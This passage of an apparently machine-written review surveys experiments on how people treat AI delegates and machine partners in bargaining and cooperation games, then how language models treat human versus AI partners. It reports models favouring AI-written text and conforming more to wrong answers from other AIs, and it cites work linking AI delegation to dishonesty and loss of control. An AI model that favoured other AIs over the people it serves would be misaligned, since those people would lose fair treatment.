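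Averaged over the two games, people offered 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 directly. The difference is about 4% of the sum, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, a 2016 paper by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that people whom a separate test classified as cooperative offered 2.6 tickets more than the rest, over three times the effect of using an agent.

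The effect was larger in the second experiment, in which 198 participants were responders and every offer gave them only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. Participants with an agent had to tell it in advance which possible offers to accept. They accepted 39% of the unfair offers, compared with 62% among people who responded directly.

De Melo and colleagues count both results as greater fairness, because people moved closer to an equal split as proposers and refused unequal splits more often as responders. But in the fourth experiment, when people negotiated with a counterpart who kept making tough, unfair offers, those acting through an agent were less likely to concede or reach an agreement. If many people used such agents, they might propose better deals but also walk away from more bad ones.

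In the third experiment, some participants stated their decisions before the game without using an agent, and they too showed more concern for fairness. This suggests that the machine itself had little effect. Stating decisions in advance is called the strategy method, and Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that it raises rejections by about 13 percentage points. That alone would account for more than half of the 23-point drop in acceptance in the second experiment.

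De Melo and colleagues propose that someone who has to decide about every possible offer looks for a rule to keep the decisions consistent, and that a fairness norm provides one. This explanation fits responders better than proposers, because a proposer who programs an agent enters a single number, just as a direct proposer does, and has no other decisions to keep consistent. The 2016 paper had instead proposed that people worry about their reputation because an agent is a lasting representation of their values. But the participants were anonymous, so they had little reputation to protect.

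A later paper by the same researchers, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), proposes a third mechanism. It covers self-driving cars in situations where a driver's interest conflicts with everyone else's. People programmed their cars to cooperate more than they would have if they had been driving. The researchers found that programming made the selfish short-term reward less salient, which encouraged cooperation. This could also explain the proposers' behaviour, because even entering one number in advance may make the tickets less tempting.

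The team did not expect this result. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, Gratch explains that earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to think AI representatives might make people more selfish.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. The British innovation foundation Nesta describes one in which groups did better when their members delegated decisions to an artificial agent. People chose agents programmed to serve the group rather than the individual. One possible reason is that delegating made people less afraid of being cheated. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by Treiman, Ho and Kool, people played an ultimatum game in which their responses trained an AI, and they gave up money to make the AI fair.

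Delegation doesn't always improve people's behaviour. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Köbis and colleagues, which found that delegating to AI can increase dishonesty. De Melo and colleagues' agents did exactly what their owners specified, so the owners couldn't leave the unpleasant part of a decision to the machine. People who give a language model a vague goal can do so more easily.

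### Facing someone else's delegate

The experiments by de Melo and colleagues also varied whether proposers believed the responder was another participant or a computer agent deciding for another participant. A script actually produced all the responses. Proposers offered 7.27 tickets when they believed the responder was a person and 6.34 when they believed it was an agent.

People might offer a delegate less because they expect it to accept less. The impunity game tests this because a proposer loses nothing if the responder refuses. Offers were lower overall in that game, but de Melo and colleagues found no sign that the gap between offers to people and offers to delegates was smaller. This suggests proposers had less regard for someone represented by a machine, even though a person stood to lose the tickets.

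Offers fell when a machine represented the recipient and rose by about the same amount when the proposer used one. If the two effects are additive, someone who programs an agent to deal with another person's agent will offer about 6.8 tickets, the same as someone dealing directly with a person.

Responders accepted unfair offers from people and delegates about as often (50% and 52%). De Melo and colleagues had found something similar when they described computers as acting intentionally. They explained it by noting that people felt less guilty about giving a computer a bad deal, but were just as envious when a computer gave them one.

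The researchers attribute the lower offers to psychological distance, meaning that a person seems further away when a machine represents them. The evidence for this is weak. They measured distance only in the second experiment, where participants felt about equally distant from people and delegates. When participants used an agent of their own, they felt more distant from their counterpart but behaved more fairly.

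According to Niszczota and Antoniou, participants in an ultimatum game run by Dvorak, Stumpf, Fehrler and Fischbacher (2025) raised the lowest offer they would accept when a language model made the offer. Godazgar and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that fairness, trust and cooperation can decline when a model makes a partner's decisions. Perhaps the results differ from de Melo's because a language model seems more capable of choosing a stingy split. People may also resent a partner who didn't bother to decide in person.

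### What people think a delegate should do

Niszczota and Antoniou studied the norms behind such reactions. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible decision was, on a scale from −1 to 1, and could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer. The bonus encourages people to report what they think others approve of, rather than only their own opinion.

In the first study, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate it was for a dictator to choose each of the 11 possible splits of £10 in whole pounds. The dictator was either a person or a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants rated the equal split highest in both cases. They rated the eight splits that gave the recipient £0 to £7 as less appropriate when the model chose them. The largest gap was 0.21, for a gift of £4, and the gap for the equal split was 0.20.

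Even an equal split lost approval when the model was the dictator, but there was no significant difference in ratings for gifts of £8 or more. This is evidence against a general objection to machines making the decision, which should have lowered the model's ratings for every split. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the model was the dictator.

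The wording of the instructions may also explain the ratings. According to the instructions, the language model would receive the £10, and possible outcomes included the model getting £8 and the recipient £2. The instructions included the fact that a person had delegated the task, but not that this person would get the money. Someone who took this literally would think the machine was keeping money it couldn't use, so keeping £5 would seem wasteful and giving everything away would seem sensible. This fits the ratings quite well.

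In the second study, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. This time, the instructions listed the payoffs as belonging to the person who had delegated the decision. Participants considered it no more appropriate to reject an offer below $5 from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to reject the model's offers of $6 or more.

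The overall rise in approval for rejecting a machine's offers therefore comes from generous offers. It doesn't support the earlier finding that participants in the 21-round game treated low offers more strictly when they came from an AI. Those participants were actually less willing to reject generous offers from an AI than from a person.

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike it when a model is too generous with its principal's money. An offer of $8 leaves the principal with $2, but rejecting it leaves the principal with nothing, so rejection doesn't protect them. Participants may have been showing that they disapproved of the offer without thinking about who would lose money if they rejected it.

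People objected less when a model rejected an offer on someone's behalf. The ratings of these rejections did not differ significantly from those of a human responder's rejections.

### Three players and an AI label

Godazgar and colleagues used a three-player bargaining experiment to test whether people fare worse when they are labeled as AI. The 2,234 participants, all in the United States, saw their opponents' labels but did not know their own. Every player was human, so the labels could not reflect any real difference in how people and machines play.

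Each round, players had up to two minutes to divide the 12 points by selecting positions on a grid. An agreement became final once at least two players had stayed on the same position for ten seconds. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and steadily lost value until it was worth nothing, so delay reduced everyone's potential earnings. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

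In groups with both labels, players labelled as human earned 87.9 pence per round on average and those labelled as AI earned 72.5 pence, about 18% less. The players labelled as AI were included in the final agreement slightly less often, and got less when they were included.

| Average in mixed groups | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
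| Earnings in those rounds | 99.6p | 87.3p |

The gap in expected earnings comes partly from exclusion and partly from worse terms. Expected earnings are the chance of being in an agreement multiplied by the earnings in it. On these figures, the gap is about 15 pence when every round counts equally. The 4.7-point difference in inclusion, multiplied by the average earnings of 93.5 pence, accounts for 4.4 pence, or 29% of the gap. The 12.3-pence difference in earnings, multiplied by the average inclusion rate of 85.9%, accounts for the other 10.6 pence, or 71%.

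Players labelled as AI were offered worse terms from the opening offers onward. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labelled as AI made a similar distinction, offering 3.23 points to the human and 2.58 to the AI. An equal three-way split would have given each player 4 points.

The gap remained when all three players joined the agreement, as they did in 58% of the agreements that the researchers could fully reconstruct. In these three-player agreements, players labelled as human earned an estimated 11.7 pence more than those labelled as AI. The last player to join received 2.6 points less than the first, but players labelled as AI were no more likely to join last. Even after the researchers accounted for the order of joining, players labelled as AI received about half a point less.

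Players labelled as human also tended to make two-player agreements with each other. When they faced one opponent of each kind, 63% of these agreements were with the opponent labelled as human. The figure for players labelled as AI was 53%, which was not clearly different from an even split.

The same preference for humans can produce both figures. In a group with two human labels, both of those players see one human and one AI, so the preference brings them together. In a group with one human label, that player sees two AIs and has no human to prefer. Players labelled as AI didn't know they had that label, so the difference between the figures doesn't mean that they cared less about labels.

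People penalised the AIs by almost the same amount whether the instructions described them as delegates or as independent. If people penalise an AI because they think no person is affected, the delegate description should have reduced the penalty.

The researchers tested whether the two descriptions were effectively equivalent, treating differences smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, or 7.1 pence, as too small to matter. Their model estimated that the delegate description reduced the gap by 0.7 pence, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 7.2 pence to an increase of 5.7 pence. The interval extends just past the 7.1 pence limit, so the test narrowly failed to establish equivalence (p = 0.051). Calculating the standard deviation from the variation between individual rounds would raise the limit to 11.8 pence, and the test would easily establish equivalence (p = 0.002). There is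 no sign that the delegate description helped, but the experiment can't exclude a moderate benefit.

Nearly a third of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, and the researchers do not report whether this depended on their label. Only 9% of those who remained said they had doubted that the AIs were real, so disbelief is unlikely to explain the weak effect of the delegate description.

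### Why a payee might help when a principal does not

These results conflict less than they seem to with the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, in which people were much more generous to a machine when a person received its money. De Melo and colleagues compared a delegate with a person, and von Schenk's participants also gave less to a machine whose money went to a person than to a person directly. People could treat a delegate worse than a person and still treat it much better than a machine that represents nobody. Only Godazgar and colleagues compared a delegate with a machine described as acting independently, and they found almost no difference.

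One explanation is that people respond to knowing that a person will be paid, rather than to the mention of a person behind the machine. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants that another participant would get the machine's money. In their delegate description, Godazgar and colleagues mentioned only that someone might have handed over their decisions, and left participants to infer who would be paid. Whichever description they had read, participants then saw their opponents labelled "AI" for ten rounds. At the end, the researchers asked participants to recall their opponents' labels, but not whether the AIs were acting for anyone. Participants who had forgotten about the delegation were in effect playing the same game as those who had never read about it.

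The number of players may also matter. In a dictator game, a player keeps any money withheld from a machine. In a group of three, that money can go to another person, and the player can compare the AI with a human opponent. Opening offers to humans were about 0.80 points higher than offers to AIs when a player faced one of each. The gap was only 0.49 points between players who faced two humans and players who faced two AIs. The AI seems to fare worse when there is a human alternative, though a sizeable gap remains without one.

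This comparison helps explain why the penalty was large, but not why describing the AI as a delegate failed to reduce it. If both opponents are people or represent people, someone who cares equally about everyone's earnings has no reason to favour the one labelled as human. Players may have expected an AI to settle for less, whoever it acted for.

The experiment by Fu and colleagues in Osaka also suggests that the number of players is not the main reason. It had only two players bargaining, and a payee still did not raise people's offers to the AI. A payee made people more willing to accept an AI's offers and, in von Schenk's experiment, more willing to share. But it has had little visible effect on offers that need the other side's agreement.

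That distinction fits the evidence better than the number of players does. But in the impunity game, proposers didn't need anyone's agreement and still gave less to a delegate than to a person. Delegates therefore can't do worse only because proposers expect a machine to settle for less.

A more direct test would repeat the three-player game with a message beside each AI label saying that a particular participant will receive the AI's earnings. If the gap shrank, the original delegate description was probably too vague. If it stayed the same, players must be penalising the AI for some reason other than believing that nobody will lose money.

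## Conduct: when behaviour outweighs the label

A player may offer an AI less because she expects it to break its promises or to settle for very little. Experience can correct either expectation. But if she offers less because she cares less about what happens to a machine, watching it play well gives her no particular reason to offer more.

### What experience should change

If the partner effect is a fixed response to machines, the gap in how players treat human and machine partners should stay the same over many rounds, as long as both partners behave alike. If the effect comes from a mistaken expectation of how the machine will behave, the gap should shrink as players see what it does.

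Suppose a player expects people to cooperate 70% of the time and machines 50%, and holds her belief about machines as firmly as if she had already watched them make ten moves. If a machine then cooperates in nine out of ten rounds, her estimate rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%. Ten rounds could therefore be enough to close a 20-point gap in expectations, though a player who held her initial belief more firmly would need more.

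Participants in a study by Karpus and colleagues expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a person and exploited it anyway, so they had no mistaken expectation for experience to correct. Experience can even widen the gap between how people treat human and machine partners, because a player who learns that a machine always cooperates also learns that she can safely take advantage of it.

### Fair, selfish and altruistic agents

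Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that disclosing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation. Wang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that concealing a machine's nature can reduce the machine penalty, but they object that concealment is deceptive. They set out to test whether a machine could get as much cooperation as a person when everyone knew it was a machine.

The researchers recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, 144 for each version of the experiment. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Before choosing, the two players exchanged four short messages, in which they could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promise.

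The machine partners ran on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and their instructions differed only in the character they specified. Altruistic agents had to maximise both players' payoffs, selfish agents only their own, and fair agents had to care about fairness while putting their own interests somewhat ahead. Participants never met the same partner twice, so they could not learn about any individual partner, but they could learn how "intelligent machines" tended to behave.

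The table covers the half of the experiment in which participants knew what their partners were.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements that participants broke | Agreements that partners broke | Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | Not applicable |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower |
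| Altruistic agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agents overcame the machine penalty. But the 3.8-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a moderate penalty could still exist. The two groups also played in different cities, the human pairs in Kunming and the people facing fair agents in Xi'an.

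Some of the penalty seems to have survived in how participants kept their promises. They agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 41% of rounds with a person (75.5% × 54.8%) and about 38% with a fair agent (87.5% × 43.2%). These rates are close because participants reached more agreements with fair agents. After agreeing, they were about 12 percentage points more likely to break their promise to a fair agent than to a person.

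The fair agents were also much more reliable than people. They broke about 10% of their agreements, while human partners broke 45%. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the fair agents' trustworthiness at 1.5 on average and that of human partners at −0.6. The machines had to behave far better than people to get roughly the same cooperation, and these ratings make distrust an unlikely explanation.

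In the other half of the experiment, participants knew only that a partner might be a machine or a person. The altruistic agents' deficit was 6.3 points, compared with 16.9 when partners were labelled, and the selfish agents' was 12.5, compared with 26.5. This fits the finding by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that people cooperate less with a machine when they are told it is one. However, the sessions again took place in different cities, and participants could, on average, tell machines from people even without the label.

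### Why altruism might fail

The altruistic agents never broke an agreement, and participants rated them as fairer, more likeable and more trustworthy than people. Participants still cooperated with them much less. A player who is sure her partner will cooperate gets 70 points by cooperating and 80 by defecting, but defecting cuts the partner's payoff from 70 to 10. In the weighted-sum model, she values cooperating at 70 and defecting at 80 − 70β, so she cooperates if β is above about 0.14.

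Von Schenk's estimates of β were well above 0.14 for people and close to zero for machines without a payee. With those values, the average player would cooperate with a perfectly reliable person and exploit a perfectly reliable machine.

But low regard cannot explain why the fair agents did 13 points better than the altruistic ones. A small risk that the partner will defect only makes defecting more attractive, because defecting gains 30 points against a defector and 10 against a cooperator. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants applied the norms they follow with each other because the fair agents resembled people, who are generally willing to cooperate but stop when others don't.

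They have some evidence for this. After the game, participants could earn a bonus by estimating how often others in the same situation had cooperated. The estimates were highest among those who had played with fair agents. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the estimates for altruistic agents as split between exploiting the agents and returning their cooperation. The estimates predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any of the ratings did. But participants gave them after ten rounds of play, and those who had cooperated might have assumed that others did too.

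Participants also rated the altruistic agents as less intelligent than people or fair agents. An agent that cooperates whatever happens may seem like a simple program that doesn't understand the game. Participants could equally have been excusing their own behaviour, since exploiting an agent is more comfortable if they think it is stupid.

Across all the agents, human cooperation was highest when the agent occasionally broke a promise. This does not show that a machine should break promises to earn cooperation, because nobody varied the number of broken promises at random, and the fair and altruistic agents had different instructions and wrote different messages. A better test would use one agent with the same messages throughout and have it break a fixed share of its agreements.

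### A repeated game with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, participants played several rounds in a row with the same partner, which gave them more chance to learn and more reason to care about what the partner would do next. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another participant, and knew which. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none.

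Without communication, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The AI nearly always opened by cooperating, whether or not it could chat. Participants did so 50–65% of the time without chat and 85–93% with chat before every round. The label was the same and the AI's first moves were almost the same, so the conversation must have changed what participants expected or made them feel bound by what they had said.

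Correcting expectations matters in this game because players earn less by exploiting the AI than by cooperating with it. Over five rounds, a player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner earns 150 points. A player who always defects earns 37 in the first round and, if the partner retaliates, as GPT-5.2 usually did, 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105. An estimated 40% of participants without chat still played as if their strategy was to defect every time, compared with about 5% or less of those who could chat. Many of these defectors had probably misjudged their partner.

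Experience may have corrected some of these mistakes even without conversation. Both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. But people also learn to cooperate with each other over repeated games, and the experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether a machine penalty existed at the start or whether it shrank.

The 8-point advantage for the AI is weak evidence that people prefer it as a partner. Participants had up to 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with a person, and the two groups played at different universities. The researchers estimated that participants were more likely to cooperate unconditionally if their partner was the AI, and more likely to copy their partner's last move if it was a person. But only 16% of the rounds in the AI group came after someone had defected, and the two strategies look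 identical until that happens.

High cooperation in this game also doesn't require concern for the AI, because a selfish player who expects retaliation will cooperate. That may be why players kept their promises so much more often here than in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Players, including the AI, kept 94–98% of their conditional promises to cooperate. Wang's participants, who would never meet their partner again and always earned more by defecting, broke more than half of their agreements with fair agents.

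### Groups, rewards and punishments

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) used only human players, as in the three-player bargaining experiment, to separate conduct from the label. Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. The researchers truthfully told players in some groups that their three partners were people, and falsely told players in other groups that their partners were machines.

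In each round, the researchers multiplied the contributed tokens by 1.6 and split the total equally among the four players, so each contributed token returned 0.4 to every player. The contributor lost 0.6 per token, while the other three gained 1.2 between them.

| What players could see or do after each round | How much less they contributed with supposed machines (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total only | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
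| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| Also pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| Also pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| Also pay to reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but a clear gap between the human groups and the supposed machine groups disappeared only when players could use both. Having both tools rather than just one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in the supposed machine groups and lowered them by 1.0 in the human groups, although the drop could be due to chance. If the drop was real, about a third of the narrowing came from people treating other people worse. The gap with both tools also doesn't differ reliably from the gap with punishment alone.

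Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players responded to rewards. When punishment was impossible, players who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as though checking whether they could get the same reward for less. With people, they kept their contributions steady. The drop with machines disappeared when punishment became possible, even though players used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish. The researchers found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that some of the penalty comes from uncertainty about what a machine will tolerate.

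Because people played every role, the researchers attribute the whole gap to the label. That is right for the total effect, but players may not have kept responding to the label for all 20 rounds. Everyone in a "machine" group believed that the others were machines. If that belief led them all to contribute less in the first round, they would then have seen low contributions from the others, which would have confirmed a low expectation that was wrong to begin with.

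The same thing could have happened in the three-player bargaining experiment, where Godazgar and colleagues found no clear change in the gap over ten rounds. A player who gets poor offers because of an AI label may have to accept one, and will then look like someone who settles for less. A gap that lasts many rounds is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed response than it seems.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when players received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but partner labels did not. Players could respond to a generous or stingy group, but they couldn't tell which partner was responsible.

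Limited feedback doesn't always remove the label's effect. Players in the first row of the table saw only the group's total and still contributed less with machines, but all three of their partners were supposedly machines. Makovi and colleagues also ran groups with only one or two supposed machines. Contributions there were no different from those in all-human groups, possibly because a contribution still benefited at least one other person. Having a few machines in a group may therefore matter much less than being the only human in it.

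### Choosing a partner

A machine's good conduct can correct a player's expectations only if she deals with the machine. Most of these experiments assigned partners, so people were certain to see how the machine behaved. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose a different partner. In an ultimatum game experiment by Erlei and colleagues (2022), responders paid to avoid AI opponents. Those who do so never find out whether the AI would have made them a good offer.

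Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that people who gained experience learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners. Godazgar and colleagues cite research in which disclosing an AI's identity affected who was chosen, and this effect changed as players learned. A label can therefore help a reliable machine in the long run. Fewer people choose the machine at first, but the label lets them associate its good behaviour with AI partners. Hiding the machine's identity avoids the initial loss but also removes this benefit.

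### What good conduct cannot correct

Beliefs about a partner's conduct should contribute most to the partner effect when a player's earnings depend on predicting what the partner will do. In the game with GPT-5.2, a short conversation was enough to make most people cooperate, and cooperating was also the profitable choice.

Another part of the gap between how people treat humans and machines remains when players already know that the machine will cooperate and can gain by letting it down. These players don't need more information about the machine. In Karpus's trust game, second players in this position exploited an AI far more often than they exploited a person. Wang's participants trusted the fair agents more than they trusted people, but broke more promises to them.

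The size of this remaining part is uncertain. The 12-point difference in broken promises comes from comparing people with machines that behaved much better, and the altruistic agents' results show that better conduct doesn't always bring better treatment. Measuring it properly would require human and machine partners with the same record of kept and broken promises, in a game where the player moves last and will never meet the partner again.

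## Language models as players: human, AI and unnamed partners

Researchers have also had language models make the decisions in these games and compared how they treat partners with different labels. A person in a laboratory may doubt the instructions or picture the stranger in the next room, but a model has only the text of the prompt, so changing one word can change all the information it has about its partner.

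### How a model plays

In these experiments, a prompt gives the rules, the stakes and the partner, and the model replies with a choice. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, pair the model with "another player" and give them $100 to divide. A proposer must state how many dollars it offers, and a responder the lowest offer it would accept. To measure how the partner's identity affects the choice, a researcher replaces "another player" with a phrase such as "a human" or "another AI agent" and changes nothing else.

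Models usually generate text with some randomness, so researchers ask a model the same question many times. Fifty answers from one model show fairly precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but not how another model would respond, or the same model to a reworded prompt, so they are not equivalent to answers from fifty people. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) question earlier dictator-game results partly because slight changes in the prompt can alter them.

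No money changes hands unless the researchers arrange it, so a model that turns down $2 normally gives up nothing. The proposer who would have kept the other $8 is often fictional. A model's gift is therefore better evidence of what it treats as the right answer than of what it would sacrifice.

### Two early experiments

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tried to give OpenAI models a stake in a dictator game by having them play for tokens, the units in which the company sells use of its models. The recipient was another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The most advanced model shared about as much as people typically share with each other, but it gave substantially less to the experimenter or the charity than to another AI.

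It is hard to know what a token is worth to a model. The experimenter is also a poor stand-in for people in general, because a human participant might well feel less need to share with the researcher running the game than with another player.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that language models showed somewhat more trust toward humans than toward other AI agents. In their trust game, a model received $10 and decided how much to send to a partner, who received three times that amount and could send some back.

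These results don't necessarily conflict, because a player in the trust game may send more to people only in the hope of getting more back. The researchers also gave the models 53 human characters to play. If a model playing a schoolteacher sends more to a person than to a machine, it may just be predicting what a schoolteacher would do, and people often treat machines less generously.

### Four patterns

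A model that treats human and AI partners differently may favour humans, AIs or copies of itself. It may also have no favourites and play more strategically against a partner it predicts will be rational. Comparing the dictator game with the ultimatum game helps to tell these explanations apart.

| Pattern | Dictator gift to an AI, compared with a human | Ultimatum offer to an AI, compared with a human |
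|---|---|---|
| Favouring humans | Smaller | Smaller |
| Favouring AI | Larger | Larger |
| Favouring copies | Larger if the AI is the same model | Larger if the AI is the same model |
| Playing strategically against a rational partner | The same | Smaller |

In an ultimatum game, a selfish model might offer an AI $1 and a person $4 just because it expects only the person to reject a low offer. The same model would give both of them nothing in a dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer, so its higher ultimatum offer to the person doesn't show that it cares more about people.

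### Predicting a rational partner

The clearest evidence of strategic adjustment comes from a game that involves no sharing. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to guess a number between 0 and 100. The guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero. People usually stop after one or two steps.

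Each model made 50 guesses with each of three labels. The table gives the median guesses of some of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

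Twenty-three of the 28 models guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans. Of the other five, four were older models that showed no reliable difference, and GPT-4.1 nano had a median guess of zero against everyone.

Kim classes 21 of the models as self-aware and concludes that they rank themselves as the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans. All 21 guessed lower against AIs than against humans, as expected, since Kim used that difference to select them. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is weaker, because twelve of them had a median guess of zero against both kinds of AI, and across all 21 the medians differed by only 1.15 points on average.

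Guessing about 20 is also a good strategy against humans. If people guess 30 on average, 20 wins and zero probably loses. The models could have learned this from the many published accounts of the game, and their guesses don't show whether they would share money with a person.

### Caution and fairness toward humans

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, though on risk rather than fairness. Nine models chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50-50 gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They chose for themselves, for a human or for another AI. When choosing for a human or another AI, they had to estimate what the recipient would prefer.

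The researchers estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the safe option. A model that compares only average payoffs would switch at about 9.5 tokens, because the guaranteed amounts came in whole tokens. Switching at a lower amount indicates more caution.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
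| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models chose more cautiously for a human than for themselves or another AI. The other four did not reliably distinguish between them. The extra caution shouldn't be read as greater generosity, because the model isn't dividing anything with the human. It may only reflect a correct prediction that most people dislike risk.

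Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the null results to the models' strong tendency to maximise the average payoff, a calculation that doesn't depend on who the beneficiary is. In the dictator game, a model with the same tendency that counted only its own payoff would keep everything, however its partner was labelled.

Some of the null results also depended on the tokens being worthless. In a later phase, the prompt linked the tokens to extra computing hardware or to stronger steering toward helpful behaviour. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious for another AI than for itself, by 0.22 tokens with hardware and 0.28 with steering. When each of a human's tokens was worth $10, it was 0.25 tokens more cautious for the human than before. GPT-5.6 Sol still did not respond to any of these stakes. A model may therefore look impartial when the points are abstract but less so when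 the prompt gives them a use.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing fairness. The researchers created 64 agents using GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Each agent divided points between two others and kept none, so it had no reason to predict anyone's response. It chose from 13 splits. In one version of the task, these ranged from 18 points for one recipient and 6 for the other, through 12 each, to roughly the reverse.

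When every recipient was an agent and the researchers had divided the agents into two arbitrary groups, the agents favoured their own group. On average, they gave about 15 points to the member of their group and 9 to the outsider. When the prompt described the other group as entirely human, they gave about 12 points to each. The pattern was the same in two other versions of the task with different trade-offs.

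The human label therefore removed a bias against outsiders, but it did not lead the agents to favour humans over their own group. The experiment used one model. Its prompts had already told the agents that they were middle-school students with names, ages and schools, so it is unclear what "human" meant.

### Following AI, and preferring its writing

Models sometimes give more weight to what other AIs say. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had 12 models answer questions after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 17.4% when the prompt labelled the others as AI assistants. With the label "human participant", it was 11.8%, which was not reliably different from the rate without labels.

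The AI label no longer had a significant effect when the models were asked to reason before answering. Even without reasoning, following another AI's answer shows trust in its judgement rather than fairness toward it, since a model could trust the AI's answer and still offer it $1 out of $10.

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, language models chose between items such as products, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the AI-written description. This is a preference between texts rather than fairness toward a partner, because the models had no partner and no money to share.

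The models may have preferred the style of the AI-written text without recognising that an AI wrote it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) suggests checking this by measuring both how often a model prefers the AI-written item and how often it recognises the item it preferred as AI-written. If a model regularly prefers AI-written items that it can't identify as such, style is the better explanation.

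A model's stated attitude is also an unreliable substitute for its choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms for 27 tasks, 100 times per task. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers then showed the same models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on the better predictor. The human was more accurate in half of the trials and the algorithm in the other half. The models chose the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and about 70% of the time in two of them, which was the opposite of what their answers about trust suggested. These models date from 2024, and the choice again concerned accuracy rather than fairness.

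### Playing against a copy

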